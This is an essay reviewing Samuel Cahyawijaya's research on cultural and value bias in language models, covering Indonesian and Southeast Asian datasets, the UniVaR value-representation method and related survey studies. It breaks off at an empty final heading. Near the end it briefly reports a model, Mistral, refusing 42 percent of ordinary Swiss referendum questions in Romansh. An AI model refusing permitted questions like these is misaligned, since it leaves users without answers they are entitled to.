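# Samuel Cahyawijaya's argument that language models should reflect non-Western and local values

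## What Cahyawijaya argues, and the evidence that models lean Western

Samuel Cahyawijaya is a natural language processing researcher, much of whose work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn mostly from English text and from the judgements of people in a few societies. Cahyawijaya argues that they therefore represent other societies badly, in both factual accuracy and the values their answers express. Cahyawijaya proposes building models with data, contributors and values from the communities that use them.

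The argument grew out of work on Indonesia, a country with more than 700 languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues started IndoNLP, a research community that has produced datasets and models for Indonesian languages since 2020. The fullest version of the argument is in *LLM for Everyone*, Cahyawijaya's (2024) doctoral thesis at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *SEACrowd* (Lovenia and colleagues, 2024), which lists Cahyawijaya last among 61 authors, presented a shared hub of data for Southeast Asian languages. By January 2025 Cahyawijaya was at Cohere, a company that develops language models, according to the proceedings of a workshop on Southeast Asian languages (Wijaya, Aji and colleagues, 2025). Cahyawijaya wrote the thesis alone and the other texts with co-authors, sometimes dozens of them.

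### How a model comes by its values

A language model begins with pre-training. It receives a very large body of text and learns to predict each next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) from the words before it. Training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability it gives to the word that actually came next. Nothing in the formula mentions values. But if most of the text comes from one society, the likeliest continuation of "a good parent should" will be whatever people in that society tend to write.

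Developers then train the model on example conversations and follow this with preference tuning. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the developers adjust the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) describes pre-training as giving a model a statistical prior over human opinions, which later tuning shifts towards the opinions in the preference data. Cahyawijaya points out that in RLHF these preferences stay implicit. If most of the people comparing answers prefer directness to tact, the model can learn that preference without anyone writing it down.

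### The argument in four steps

The argument runs through several texts, and its steps are these:

1. Training data and tuning come mainly from English and from a few societies. In the thesis introduction Cahyawijaya recalls that language research began with English although the world has over 7,000 languages, and lists Anglocentricity and monoculturalism among the costs. The abstract of *SEACrowd* links the dominance of English data to cultural misrepresentation. On tuning, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, add that paid annotators and RLHF practice differ between languages, and cite a finding that most English-language models from North America show "American coastal liberal values".

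2. Models therefore handle other cultures less well and answer from other people's values. Cahyawijaya reviews studies to this effect, among them one that found a bias towards Western entities even when the models were working in Arabic. Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model*, extend the complaint to models that handle images, and blame training data in which certain regions dominate.

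3. Translation does not repair this. Cahyawijaya objects in the thesis introduction to the old habit of treating other languages as something to translate into English, and later warns that training on translated text may improve a model's command of a language while misrepresenting the culture of its speakers.

4. So the data, the contributors and the values should come from the communities concerned. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, apply this to images from Southeast Asia, for which they recruited contributors from the region. In the conclusion of the thesis Cahyawijaya extends it to values, and wants models to share those of "the communities they serve".

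The step about translation is open to question because Cahyawijaya uses translation too. For a task in an underrepresented language (one with little training data, however many people speak it), Cahyawijaya recommends translating the input into English wherever a good translation system exists. The 2026 paper on regional adaptation, which means fitting a general model to one region, likewise adds training material translated from English into Southeast Asian languages. These uses of translation are consistent with the argument only if it makes the narrow claim that translated text can teach a model to work in a language but does not teach it the speakers' culture.

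The argument also assumes that a model ought to express the values of the people who use it, which no measurement can establish. Cahyawijaya mostly takes this for granted. The reasons in the thesis are practical. Models that get a culture wrong create barriers for people who don't speak the dominant language, further marginalize minorities, and may offend people by stereotyping them. I think these are good reasons for a model to know a culture well, but weaker reasons for it to agree with that culture, since a chatbot can describe the rules of Javanese politeness correctly without telling anyone to follow them.

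### Two meanings of "alignment"

Cahyawijaya asks three research questions in the thesis: whether multilingual models serve all languages equally, whether they represent diverse cultural values, and how to improve them on both counts without damaging what they already do well. The thesis uses "alignment" throughout in two senses that are easy to confuse.

Cross-lingual alignment is a technique for making a model represent a sentence and its translation in the same way. If $x$ is an English sentence and $y$ is its translation in Sundanese, a language of western Java, the goal is $f(x;\theta) = f(y;\theta)$, where $f$ is the model's internal representation. The model can then use what it learned in English when it works in Sundanese. Cahyawijaya trained models on a few thousand such sentence pairs and reports gains of 5 to 10 percent in F1, a standard accuracy measure, on underrepresented languages.

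Value alignment means training a model so that its answers fit human values and preferences. Cahyawijaya divides it into following instructions, matching people's unstated preferences, and keeping to stated principles.

The two aims can conflict. If a model represents a question about caring for elderly parents the same way in English and in Sundanese, it will tend to give speakers of both languages the same advice. This consistency is the goal of cross-lingual alignment, but it can keep the Sundanese answer from reflecting Sundanese family life.

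Over time the work has moved towards values. The IndoNLP projects from 2020 onwards dealt mainly with language tasks such as sentiment analysis, translation and text generation. On 11 April 2024, some months before the thesis, Cahyawijaya and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on UniVaR, a method for comparing the values that different models express. By 2026 they were writing about "regional value alignment". The work on language has also continued. In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), with Cahyawijaya as last author, study how models represent the same meaning across languages and how to control which language they answer in.

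Cahyawijaya's thesis also broadens which languages count as underrepresented. German has plenty of data and Sundanese has little, but he writes that any language other than English can count as culturally underrepresented. His distinction is therefore between English and all other languages, including Western ones such as German.

### Testing the premise

The imbalance in the training data is the easiest part to confirm. Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, reports that about 89.7 percent of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 was in English, and that only about 5 percent of Llama 3's was not. The large commercial developers do not publish comparable figures.

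Cahyawijaya's tests of models in 18 languages of Indonesia give some evidence on whether the imbalance shows in what models can do. On a two-option test of the meaning of figures of speech, the large models scored 52 to 58 percent in Javanese and Sundanese, where guessing would give 50. The best of them scored almost 73 percent on everyday reasoning with local content in Indonesian, the national language. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

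For values, the broadest independent test is the one by Liu and colleagues. They took 144 opinion questions from the World Values Survey, which has put the same questionnaire to more than 1,000 people in each of 66 countries and regions. They put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and asked each model to state what percentage of answers should fall on each option. They then compared those percentages with the real ones, country by country:

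$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD\big(D_M(q), D_c(q)\big)}{|N|-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $|N|$ is the number of options, and $D_M$ and $D_c$ are the model's and the country's answers. $WD$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Suppose a question has four options from "very important" to "not at all important". The model splits its answers evenly between the first two, while everyone in the country picks the second. Half the model's answers must move one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83.

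DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, with Canada also in the top six. Egypt came last at 0.786, just below Myanmar at 0.788. On a four-option question, these scores correspond to missing by about a third of a step for the United States and nearly two thirds for Egypt. Shuffling the options or changing the examples in the prompt barely altered the pattern.

"Western" describes that pattern only roughly. Slovakia and Mongolia also scored high, which Liu and colleagues had not expected and which the amount of text in a language cannot explain. A second comparison, with the average of all the countries' answers, partly explains these scores. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia are closer to that average than to the model, so a model with middling opinions would score well on them anyway. Comparing the model with the average also gives better evidence of a tilt than the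 raw ranking does. DeepSeek-R1 fits the United States about as well as the average does, fits some developed countries better, and fits most countries worse, especially Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

China was among the six countries where DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, although a Chinese company made the model. Cahyawijaya and colleagues had suggested in the UniVaR paper that models from Chinese institutions might carry additional Chinese values. But DeepSeek-R1 behaved much like GPT-4 on these questions, which were asked in English. Where a model is made seems to matter less here than they suggested, though the study did not examine training data and cannot show what matters instead.

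Asking in the local language also brought the models' answers closer to local opinion. Liu and colleagues tested eight models in ten countries, using eight languages and three styles of prompt, and found this improvement in over 82 percent of the 240 cases. The gains were modest; for China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837. The ten countries did not include Indonesia, Egypt or Myanmar, so the study does not show whether the local language helps where models match local opinion least. An earlier study of the model Claude, by Durmus and co-authors in 2023, found no such benefit from Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but it inferred opinions from the model's internal word probabilities, which may explain the different result.

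One of the Chinese results complicates Cahyawijaya's diagnosis. Telling the models, in English, to answer as a person from China raised the average score to 0.836, practically as much as asking in Chinese. The instruction helped GPT-5 much more than the change of language did, with scores of 0.895 and 0.860 respectively. The model evidently had information about Chinese opinion that it did not use by default. More Chinese data might do little to fix this, whereas different preference tuning might help a good deal.

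Barkin, an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, describes a similar example from ordinary use. A friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a serious family dispute. ChatGPT replied in flawless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who did not respect his boundaries. Indonesian families would tend to look for consensus and harmony instead. This is a secondhand account of one conversation, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives such advice.

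Barkin also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about *malu*, an Indonesian word that dictionaries translate as "shame" but anthropologists describe as an awareness of one's place among other people. The models mentioned this social side when asked to define the word, but when asked for advice about a scenario that used it, all three treated *malu* as a private feeling to manage through self-reflection and confidence. Barkin does not report the number of trials.

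## Why the data should come from the communities themselves

Barkin's friend received advice in flawless Indonesian, but the models of 2024 could hardly write an acceptable sentence in many of Indonesia's other languages. Cahyawijaya measured the difference in the thesis by testing six models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command-R, on Indonesian and 17 local languages. Most of the 17 have over a million speakers. Javanese has about 100 million, more than German by Cahyawijaya's figures.

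In one group of tests, the models classified texts, for example by the emotion they express. Command-R scored 91.8 out of 100 in Indonesian and averaged 75.6 in the local languages. The four open models scored 45 to 50 in Indonesian and about 40 in the local languages, where simple statistical classifiers reached about 67. The classifiers had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples, while the language models had only an instruction. The exact size of the drop from Indonesian to the local languages is uncertain because the scores come from different datasets.

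Writing was harder for the models than classifying. Cahyawijaya hired native speakers to grade sentences that the models had translated, from A down to D. In Indonesian, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Command-R got better grades than the human reference translations. In Sundanese, the best models got an A or a B for only about 20 percent of their sentences. In Minangkabau, a language of western Sumatra with 8 million speakers, even the two best models got a D for about 70 percent of theirs.

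The models did about as well on five languages closely related to Indonesian as on Javanese and Sundanese, which are more common in training data, but much worse on the ten remaining languages. Cahyawijaya concludes that developers can either train on a neglected language directly or add more text in a larger related language. The second option is cheaper, but it can be expected to help only with vocabulary and grammar, not with local knowledge such as how a Minangkabau family divides an inheritance.

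The large models did little better than guessing on figures of speech in Javanese and Sundanese. The best score, about 60 percent, came from XLM-R, an older and much smaller model that Cahyawijaya had trained for the task on English examples only. Cahyawijaya takes the low scores as a sign of weak cultural understanding. But a model will also fail if it doesn't know the words, and XLM-R's lead suggests that training on the task matters too. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the models' difficulty was cultural.

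### Pooling the data that already exists

Cahyawijaya and co-authors had been working on the shortage of data for some years. *IndoNLG* (2021) presented a cleaned collection of text in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, and a model trained on it, IndoBART. In their tests, IndoBART performed almost as well as the largest multilingual model, which had about five times as many parameters. Well-chosen local text could evidently make up for much of the difference in size, at least in the three languages for which they had enough of it.

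For other languages, part of the problem was finding the data. In *NusaCrowd*, a call for volunteers, Cahyawijaya, Aji and colleagues (2022) complained that Indonesian datasets were scattered over many sites and that many researchers never released theirs. Some were not used to sharing data, some faced restrictions from a university or funder, and others regarded the data as their property. The organisers asked volunteers to describe each dataset in a public catalogue and to write a short program that loads it in a standard format. NusaCrowd keeps no copies, so the data stay with their owners.

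Volunteers needed 10 points to become co-authors of the resulting paper. Registering a dataset earned 2 points, with 3 more for most local languages, 2 for an uncommon task and 2 for speech or images. A speech-recognition dataset in Buginese, a language of Sulawesi, was therefore worth 9 points, and the program to load it another 3. An Indonesian sentiment-analysis dataset was worth 2. The organisers halved the points for data scraped, labelled or translated by machine without a human check.

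The second NusaCrowd paper, by Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2022), reports that the project collected 137 datasets covering 19 languages, including 14 that had been private. The benefit of pooling data was clearest in speech recognition. A model trained only on Minangkabau recordings had a word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, of 100 percent. Training on 17 combined datasets in eight languages lowered this to 17 percent. For Buginese, the rate fell from 100 to 42 percent.

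Another of their experiments counts against a simple preference for local data. They trained XLM-R to judge whether one sentence follows from another, once on 11,000 Indonesian examples and once on a multilingual set of 122,000, and then applied each version to other classification tasks in Indonesian and local languages. The multilingual version did much better, but its training set was eleven times larger, so the experiment doesn't show which would do better at equal size. A developer choosing between a small local set and a very large general one would still do better with the large one on tasks like these, which need little knowledge of local life.

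*SEACrowd* extended the method to all of Southeast Asia, with a threshold of 20 points and a bonus for the languages with the fewest resources. It catalogued 498 datasets in 980 of the region's 1,308 languages. But more than 700 of those languages have only one or two datasets, often just a word list or unlabelled text, and only 23 have 20 or more. Data for sentiment analysis exist in 22 languages.

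The contributors also checked the origins of the 259 portions of data they used for evaluation. About 70 percent lacked cultural relevance, many because they were machine translations from English. About 20 percent came from local news, social media and similar outlets, and only about 10 percent came from projects intended to capture local culture. Culturally grounded data, meaning material that comes from a community's own life and not from English, was thus scarce even in a collection made for the region. Somebody has to produce the missing material, because better cataloguing will not supply it.

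### What the regional tests found

*SEACrowd* compared 19 language models from 2024 or earlier. Aya-101, a general model trained on 101 languages, scored highest on understanding Southeast Asian languages. Models made for a single country mostly did worse, probably because they covered too few of the languages in the test.

One of these was Cendol, a family of models that Cahyawijaya and co-authors released in 2024 for Indonesian and 18 local languages. Its two versions had the most uneven scores across languages of any models in the comparison. Their Gini coefficients, which would be 0 if they did equally well in every language, were 0.378 and 0.267, compared with 0.095 for Aya-101. The comparison is partly unfair to Cendol, which was not designed for Thai or Khmer.

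The models ranked differently on how natural their writing was. The contributors trained a classifier to tell ordinary text from "translationese", the slightly foreign style of translated prose, and ran it on the models' answers in nine languages. It classified 37 percent of the answers from one Cendol version as natural, compared with 17 percent for GPT-4 and 8 percent for Aya-101. SEA-LION, a model made for the region, scored highest at 59 percent. The model that scored best on understanding produced the least natural prose, which gives some support for training on text that local people wrote.

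This is weak support, though. The classifier misclassified about one in five examples in its own test. It also judged only 9 percent of the English answers to be natural, a smaller share than in any other language. *SEACrowd* specifies that "English" here means English as used in Southeast Asia, but the result still casts doubt on whether the classifier was detecting translation rather than some other feature of chatbot prose.

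Other researchers have since used the Indonesian work. *Lius* (2026) starts from three Cendol models to build a translation system for Kupang Malay, which has around 200,000 speakers, and mixes in 1,000 of Cendol's original training examples so that the models keep their earlier abilities. For a language that small, an existing model of neighbouring languages is probably more useful than any model its speakers could afford to train from scratch. *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests for 20 Indonesian languages, cites NusaCrowd and Cendol as earlier work.

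### Scraped, translated and original text compared

The cheapest way to produce new text is to translate what already exists. *NusaWrites* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023) compared translation with scraping Wikipedia and with asking native speakers to write original paragraphs. For the translations, native speakers put Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews into their own languages. The original paragraphs were at least 100 words long and covered set subjects, such as folk tales, local food or the saddest experience of the writer's life. The comparison included Javanese, Sundanese, Madurese, Minangkabau and Buginese, although Buginese had no translations.

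The first measure was variety of vocabulary. A simple count of different words would favour the largest collection, so the team used measures that do not depend on size. One of them is the moving-average type-token ratio:

$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1}\frac{V_i}{w}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the collection, $w$ is the length of a window that moves along the text one word at a time, and $V_i$ is the number of different words in the window at position $i$. The window was 20 words long, so a window with 18 different words scores 0.9.

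Translation scored slightly higher than original writing on this measure in Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, and Wikipedia scored slightly higher in Minangkabau. The one large difference was in Buginese, where Wikipedia scored very low because it consists mostly of short, nearly identical articles. Many of them are evidently about France, since the most common foreign words include Somme, Dordogne and the names of other French departments.

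The team next trained a very small language model on each collection and measured how well it predicted a separate set of posts and reviews. Both kinds of commissioned text led to better predictions than Wikipedia did. With equal amounts of text, translation did slightly better than original writing, but the test favoured translation because the posts and reviews were translated from Indonesian.

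The team assessed cultural content, the measure that mattered most for the argument, by counting words. Loan words from English and other languages made up about 0.1 percent of the original writing, 1 percent of the translations, and 5 to 15 percent of Wikipedia in three of the languages. In Minangkabau Wikipedia, the word "asteroid" alone made up 2 percent of the text.

A simple explanation for the gap between translation and original writing is that the translated texts were hotel reviews. The most common loan words in the translations are "ac" (air conditioning), "wifi", "hotel", "tv" and "airy" (apparently the name of a hotel chain). Different source texts might have removed most of the gap. Loan words also aren't always a sign of foreign culture, since people in Java watch television too.

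The team also counted 15 words from everyday Indonesian life, including *sate* (grilled skewers), *angkot* (a shared minibus) and *doa* (prayer). The paper's printed percentages appear to divide some of these counts by the wrong totals. Recalculated from the raw counts, the rates per 100,000 words are roughly these:

| Language | Wikipedia | Translation from Indonesian | Original writing |
|---|---|---|---|
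| Javanese | 9 | 36 | 33 |
| Madurese | 6 | 36 | 48 |
| Minangkabau | 2 | 59 | 39 |
| Sundanese | 6 | 58 | 55 |

Both kinds of commissioned text contain far more of these words than Wikipedia does, but neither consistently contains more than the other. Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude in their abstract that original writing is superior in vocabulary and cultural content. Their results support this conclusion when original writing is compared with scraped text, but hardly at all when it is compared with translation.

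This result may not count against the claim that translation is not enough, because the translators were working from Indonesian. Translating an Indonesian's complaint about an *angkot* into Sundanese produces a Sundanese text about an *angkot*, whereas translating an American's complaint about the subway would produce one about the subway. The important factor seems to be whose life the source text describes. If so, the objection applies to translation from English and much less to translation between neighbouring languages. NusaWrites did not include translations from English, so it did not test the main case.

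Counting words is also a limited measure of culture. Several of the 15 words, such as *indomie* (a brand of instant noodles) and *gojek* (a ride-hailing app), belong to Indonesia as a whole, and a text could use them all without containing anything particular to West Sumatra. The assigned topics probably brought out more of local life than the table shows. Writers described traditional houses and ceremonies, and the prompts on shame (the dictionary translation of *malu*) included being in debt and being laughed at by classmates. A translated hotel review is unlikely to cover any of this. The study did not test whether a model trained on such paragraphs would give better advice about *malu*.

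Original writing is also slow to collect. Of 892 people who applied to write or translate, 127 qualified and 83 agreed to take part, though some later dropped out. For translation into Buginese, which has about 4 million speakers, the team found one suitable candidate. The writers had about 15 weeks and met online every two weeks to go over their mistakes.

### Images, and what participation is for

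Scraping worked much better for images. For SEA-VL, the project behind the 2025 paper *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?*, Cahyawijaya and co-authors collected pictures of Southeast Asian life from volunteers, the web, and image generators. They had good reason to seek new material because every dataset of captioned images in NusaCrowd had been translated from English. About 85 percent of the images from the web were culturally relevant, and they cost less than images from volunteers. The generated images did not reliably represent the region's cultures. In all, the project gathered 1.28 million images.

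These results weaken the common argument that only members of a community can supply material about it, since most of the pictures did not have to come from recruits. People still had to judge relevance, because about one in seven of the images from the web did not belong, and someone who has never been to a Javanese wedding may not notice that a picture shows a different ceremony. But judging a picture takes seconds, far less time than writing 100 words of good Madurese. A project with little money might do best to scrape widely and pay local people to check the results.

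That advice would fail for Buginese text. Wedding guests post photographs anyway, and a photograph of a Buginese wedding is useful whatever language its caption is in, but few people have chosen to write Buginese prose online. Scraping also depends on participation, because it works where a community has already posted about its own life, unpaid. For most of the 700 languages with one or two datasets, speakers will have to write or record the material themselves.

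Fairness is another reason to involve a community, and it would hold even if scraped data produced equally good models. NusaCrowd left datasets under their owners' control and made its contributors authors. NusaWrites obtained its writers' consent and paid them more than the average minimum wage in Indonesia. People whose pictures are collected by a crawler get none of this.

The people involved so far are a small part of these communities. *SEACrowd* describes its contributors as mainly researchers and engineers who live in the region, and it rewarded them with co-authorship of an academic paper, which matters far more to a doctoral student in Bandung than to a rice farmer in Madura. NusaWrites paid writers from a wider group, but chose them partly for their education and experience with language work.

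## Measuring which values a model expresses

Researchers have to find out which values a model's answers express before they can show that it answers from other people's values. Liu and colleagues did this with a questionnaire written for people. Cahyawijaya and colleagues consider questionnaires too coarse, because each sorts values along a few dimensions. They count six in Geert Hofstede's theory of national cultures, ten in the World Values Survey and 19 in Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Their alternative, Universal Value Representation (UniVaR), converts a model's answer into a point in a space with many more dimensions, none of them named in advance. Answers that express similar values should lie close together. Cahyawijaya and colleagues applied UniVaR to 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

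### From a question to a point

The team began with 87 values, such as individualism versus collectivism, drawn from five sources. The main text names the World Values Survey and theories by Hofstede, Schwartz and Milton Rokeach. An appendix gives a slightly different list, which includes ratings of media bias by AllSides, an American company. GPT-4 wrote 50 scenarios for each value, and a second model, Mixtral, turned them into questions. After a manual check, 4,296 questions remained, and four paraphrases of each brought the total to 21,480.

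One question asks whether you would rather work overtime to finish a project or delegate tasks to protect your work-life balance. The translation system NLLB-200 translates the question from English into the other languages in the study, 25 in all, and each model answers in the languages it supports. In the paper's illustration, Llama 2 answers in English that it would delegate. ChatGLM, a Chinese model, answers in Chinese that it would work overtime because the task is part of its responsibility. JAIS, a model built for Arabic, gives the same answer as ChatGLM in Arabic.

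NLLB-200 then translates the answers back into English so that the script and vocabulary don't reveal the original language. In the illustration, one of the two answers about overtime becomes a preference for delegating when translated into English. This is probably a mistake in the illustration, but a real translation error of this kind would reverse the value that an answer expresses. The risk also varies by language. NLLB-200 scores 67 out of 100 when translating Indonesian into English and 34 when translating Quechua on chrF++, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one.

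Eight of the 15 models supplied about a million pairs of questions and answers for training, and the team kept the other seven models for testing. The team counts each of the 127 combinations of model and language as a separate source with its own values, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese are two sources.

The last step is to train a network that turns answers into points. At each training step it receives a batch of $B$ pairs of samples. The two samples in a pair come from the same source but contain different questions. The network converts them into vectors $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and training lowers a quantity called the InfoNCE loss:

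$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(Z_1^{(i)},Z_2^{(i)})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(Z_1^{(i)},Z_2^{(j)})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. The fraction compares a sample's similarity to its true partner with its similarity to all the candidates in the batch. With a batch of 64, if the network scores every candidate as equally similar, the fraction is 1/64 and the loss is log 64, or about 4.16. If the fraction rises to 1/2, the loss falls to 0.69. Training therefore makes the vectors for answers from the same source more similar and those for answers from different sources less similar.

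The paper states a more ambitious aim, which is to find a representation $Z$ that maximizes

$$I(\vartheta_{\text{value}};Z)-H(Z).$$

The first term is the information that $Z$ carries about whatever in the model determines its values, and the second is the total information in $Z$. $Z$ should contain the values and as little else as possible. But the loss rewards encoding anything that two samples from one source have in common. Since the samples contain different questions, their topics don't help match them, but shared values might, and so might a shared habit of answering in numbered lists.

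### Naming the source of an answer

Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested UniVaR by using it to identify the source of a single answer to a new question. For each answer, they predicted the most common source among the 50 nearest labelled answers in the space. This was right 20.37 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 0.78 percent of the time, and LaBSE, the best of seven general-purpose ways of representing text, was right 4.03 percent of the time.

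UniVaR's lead over LaBSE was much smaller in a second test, where the team trained a simple linear classifier on each representation. UniVaR scored 18.67 percent and LaBSE 11.76 percent, so LaBSE already contains a good deal of the information needed to identify a source. UniVaR's training places answers from the same source near each other, which is what the first test measures.

To check that this information concerns values, the team tried questions unrelated to values, such as a request to write a standard algorithm in Python. UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6 percent, while LaBSE's rose to 6.6 percent. The published paper presents the fall as clear evidence that UniVaR captures values. In the thesis, Cahyawijaya more cautiously calls UniVaR "partially affected" by features such as writing style. Its 2.6 percent accuracy is still about three times the rate expected from guessing.

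The fall could also have happened because the network was trained only on value questions and does badly on any unfamiliar kind of text. A better control, which the team did not run, would be to train the same network on answers about cooking or programming. If it identified their sources just as well, writing habits alone could account for the 20 percent.

Cahyawijaya's team tested UniVaR for traces of translation, using English versions of speeches from the European Parliament. A classifier could identify the original language 8.4 percent of the time from UniVaR's representation, compared with 12 to 18 percent from general-purpose representations. When the team recast the sentences as questions and answers that included machine-translated text, the classifier's accuracy with UniVaR rose to 17.1 percent, still lower than with all but one of the others. UniVaR therefore retains fewer traces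 of translation than most alternatives, but it retains more in the question-and-answer format it was trained on.

### The map of languages

Cahyawijaya and colleagues then flattened the space into a two-dimensional map. Answers in the same language form clusters, even when they come from different models. Indonesian, Malay and Arabic lie close together, which the researchers attribute to shared Islamic values. Chinese, Japanese and Korean also lie close together, which they attribute to Confucian and Buddhist values, as do German, French and Spanish, which they attribute to a common European heritage. English lies some way from French and German. They got similar results from each of four sets of questions.

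They also say their map resembles the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their people's answers to the World Values Survey and puts English-speaking countries in their own group. The comparison is visual, and the paper reports no correlation between the two maps. UMAP, the flattening technique, also preserves close neighbours better than distances between far-apart clusters.

Some of the separation between languages follows from how the team trained the network. They labelled ChatGLM's English and Chinese answers as different sources, so the loss rewarded the network for separating them. But the loss also rewarded it for separating two models that answer in the same language, and those answers still ended up together. Answers from models that took no part in training, such as ChatGPT, also group by language. The map's most informative result is therefore that answers in one language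 must share something that outweighs the differences between models, though it is harder to establish whether what they share is a set of values.

English answers might stand apart on the map because they are the only ones that weren't translated with NLLB-200. The paper's explanation is that colonization and mass immigration gave English-speaking societies distinct values, but either cause would produce the same pattern. The closeness of Arabic and Indonesian is better evidence that the map reflects values, because the two languages are unrelated. Malay adds little evidence because it is closely related to Indonesian and only ChatGPT answered in it.

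The authors also compared individual answers from distant parts of the map. One question was whether to get an experimental vaccine. In English, ChatGPT declined to give personal medical advice and recommended asking a professional. In Chinese, it called vaccination very important and recommended getting it as soon as possible if eligible. The authors describe this as a contrast between freedom of choice and social responsibility, but the English answer does not mention freedom, and the Chinese one mentions preventing disease but not duty to others. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT more thoroughly in English to avoid giving medical advice. The Chinese answer also does not address the word "experimental", which may have been lost in translation.

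Another example goes against the usual stereotype. The question was whether to give all one's money to a noble cause. The English answer from SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, praised the sacrifice, while ChatGLM's Chinese answer called it a personal choice and recommended keeping a financial safety net. A distance on the map shows that two sets of answers differ, but one has to read the answers to find out how.

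### Translated training data

The paper reports that Aya and JAIS, whose developers trained them on large amounts of translated text, gave answers that lie close together on the map whatever the language. This bears directly on Cahyawijaya's warning about translation, because one would expect such a result from a model that learns Arabic largely from translated English. NusaWrites compared only the texts themselves, so this is more direct evidence that translated training data affects the values in a model's answers.

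In the thesis, Cahyawijaya compares JAIS with Yi and SeaLLM, two models described as having learned from more natural text, whose English and Chinese answers are further apart. But the thesis's table of models lists SeaLLM as "translation-heavy" and doesn't classify Aya. That leaves a contrast between JAIS and Yi, which differ in their developers, tuning and second language as well as their training text. Isolating the effect of translation would require training otherwise identical models on different shares of translated text.

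UniVaR itself depends on translation. Language models wrote its questions in English, based on value theories that come mostly from American and European scholarship. A question that would matter only in an Indonesian village was unlikely to be included. By Cahyawijaya's own standards, these questions are not culturally grounded data, although using the same questions everywhere makes the answers easier to compare.

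### When language stands in for culture

UniVaR uses the answers in a language as its only evidence about the culture of that language's speakers, so Spanish has to represent both Mexico and Spain. Cahyawijaya and colleagues concede in a footnote that using a culture's main language does not guarantee an accurate picture of it. In the thesis, Cahyawijaya lists this reliance on language as a limitation to overcome. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing models with survey respondents country by country. It separates Egypt, Jordan and Morocco within Arabic, and Britain, Kenya and the United States within English.

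The choice of languages also limits what UniVaR can contribute to the wider argument. The paper describes all 25 as high-resource, which overstates the resources available for Quechua and Haitian Creole, in which only ChatGPT answered. None of Indonesia's local languages is included, so UniVaR has not measured anything in Javanese, Sundanese, or the smaller local languages in which Cahyawijaya found models weakest. A question asked in Indonesian counts towards the same cluster whether the person asking is in Java or Sumatra.

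Taken at face value, the map somewhat weakens Cahyawijaya's complaint that models impose other people's values. The paper concludes that the values in a model "largely come from the culture of the language they are trained in". If so, people who use Indonesian already get answers that partly reflect Indonesian culture. Both claims can be true if answers in every language lean towards English-speaking opinion while the languages keep their relative positions on the map. UniVaR cannot detect such a lean because the map doesn't include people's own values. Nobody asked Indonesian speakers whether the Indonesian answers matched theirs. The ethics statement acknowledges this limit, saying that UniVaR is not a benchmark of how adequately any model is aligned.

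Studies of newer models suggest that the effect of language varies a great deal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the questions, while Mistral did so on only 50 percent. French- and German-speaking Swiss often vote differently, and GPT-5.4's consistent answers don't reflect that division. Mistral's answers suggest that a model can also differ between languages without reflecting the people who speak them. It answered yes to 17 percent of the questions in German. In Romansh it refused 42 percent of the questions and answered yes to 82 percent of the rest, or about 48 percent of the total if refusals are counted as no.

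*GYROval* (2026) gave eleven models identical translated questions and found that changing the language shifted their scores but left the models in nearly the same order. Agreement between the rankings was 0.90 for values about personal freedom and 0.79 for religious versus secular values, where 1 would mean no change beyond sampling noise. This fits poorly with UniVaR's map, on which language matters more than the choice of model. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) likewise found few significant differences between English and Chinese answers, though GPT and DeepSeek each differed on two of Hofstede's dimensions.

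By contrast, *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) built 86,400 test items in six languages around Chinese social values, and found that the same dilemma could get different answers in different languages. These four studies measure different things, and UniVaR may detect differences too subtle for any named scale. Still, UniVaR's clusters from 2024 are a poor guide to how much a current model's answers will change with the language.

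### Using UniVaR as a yardstick

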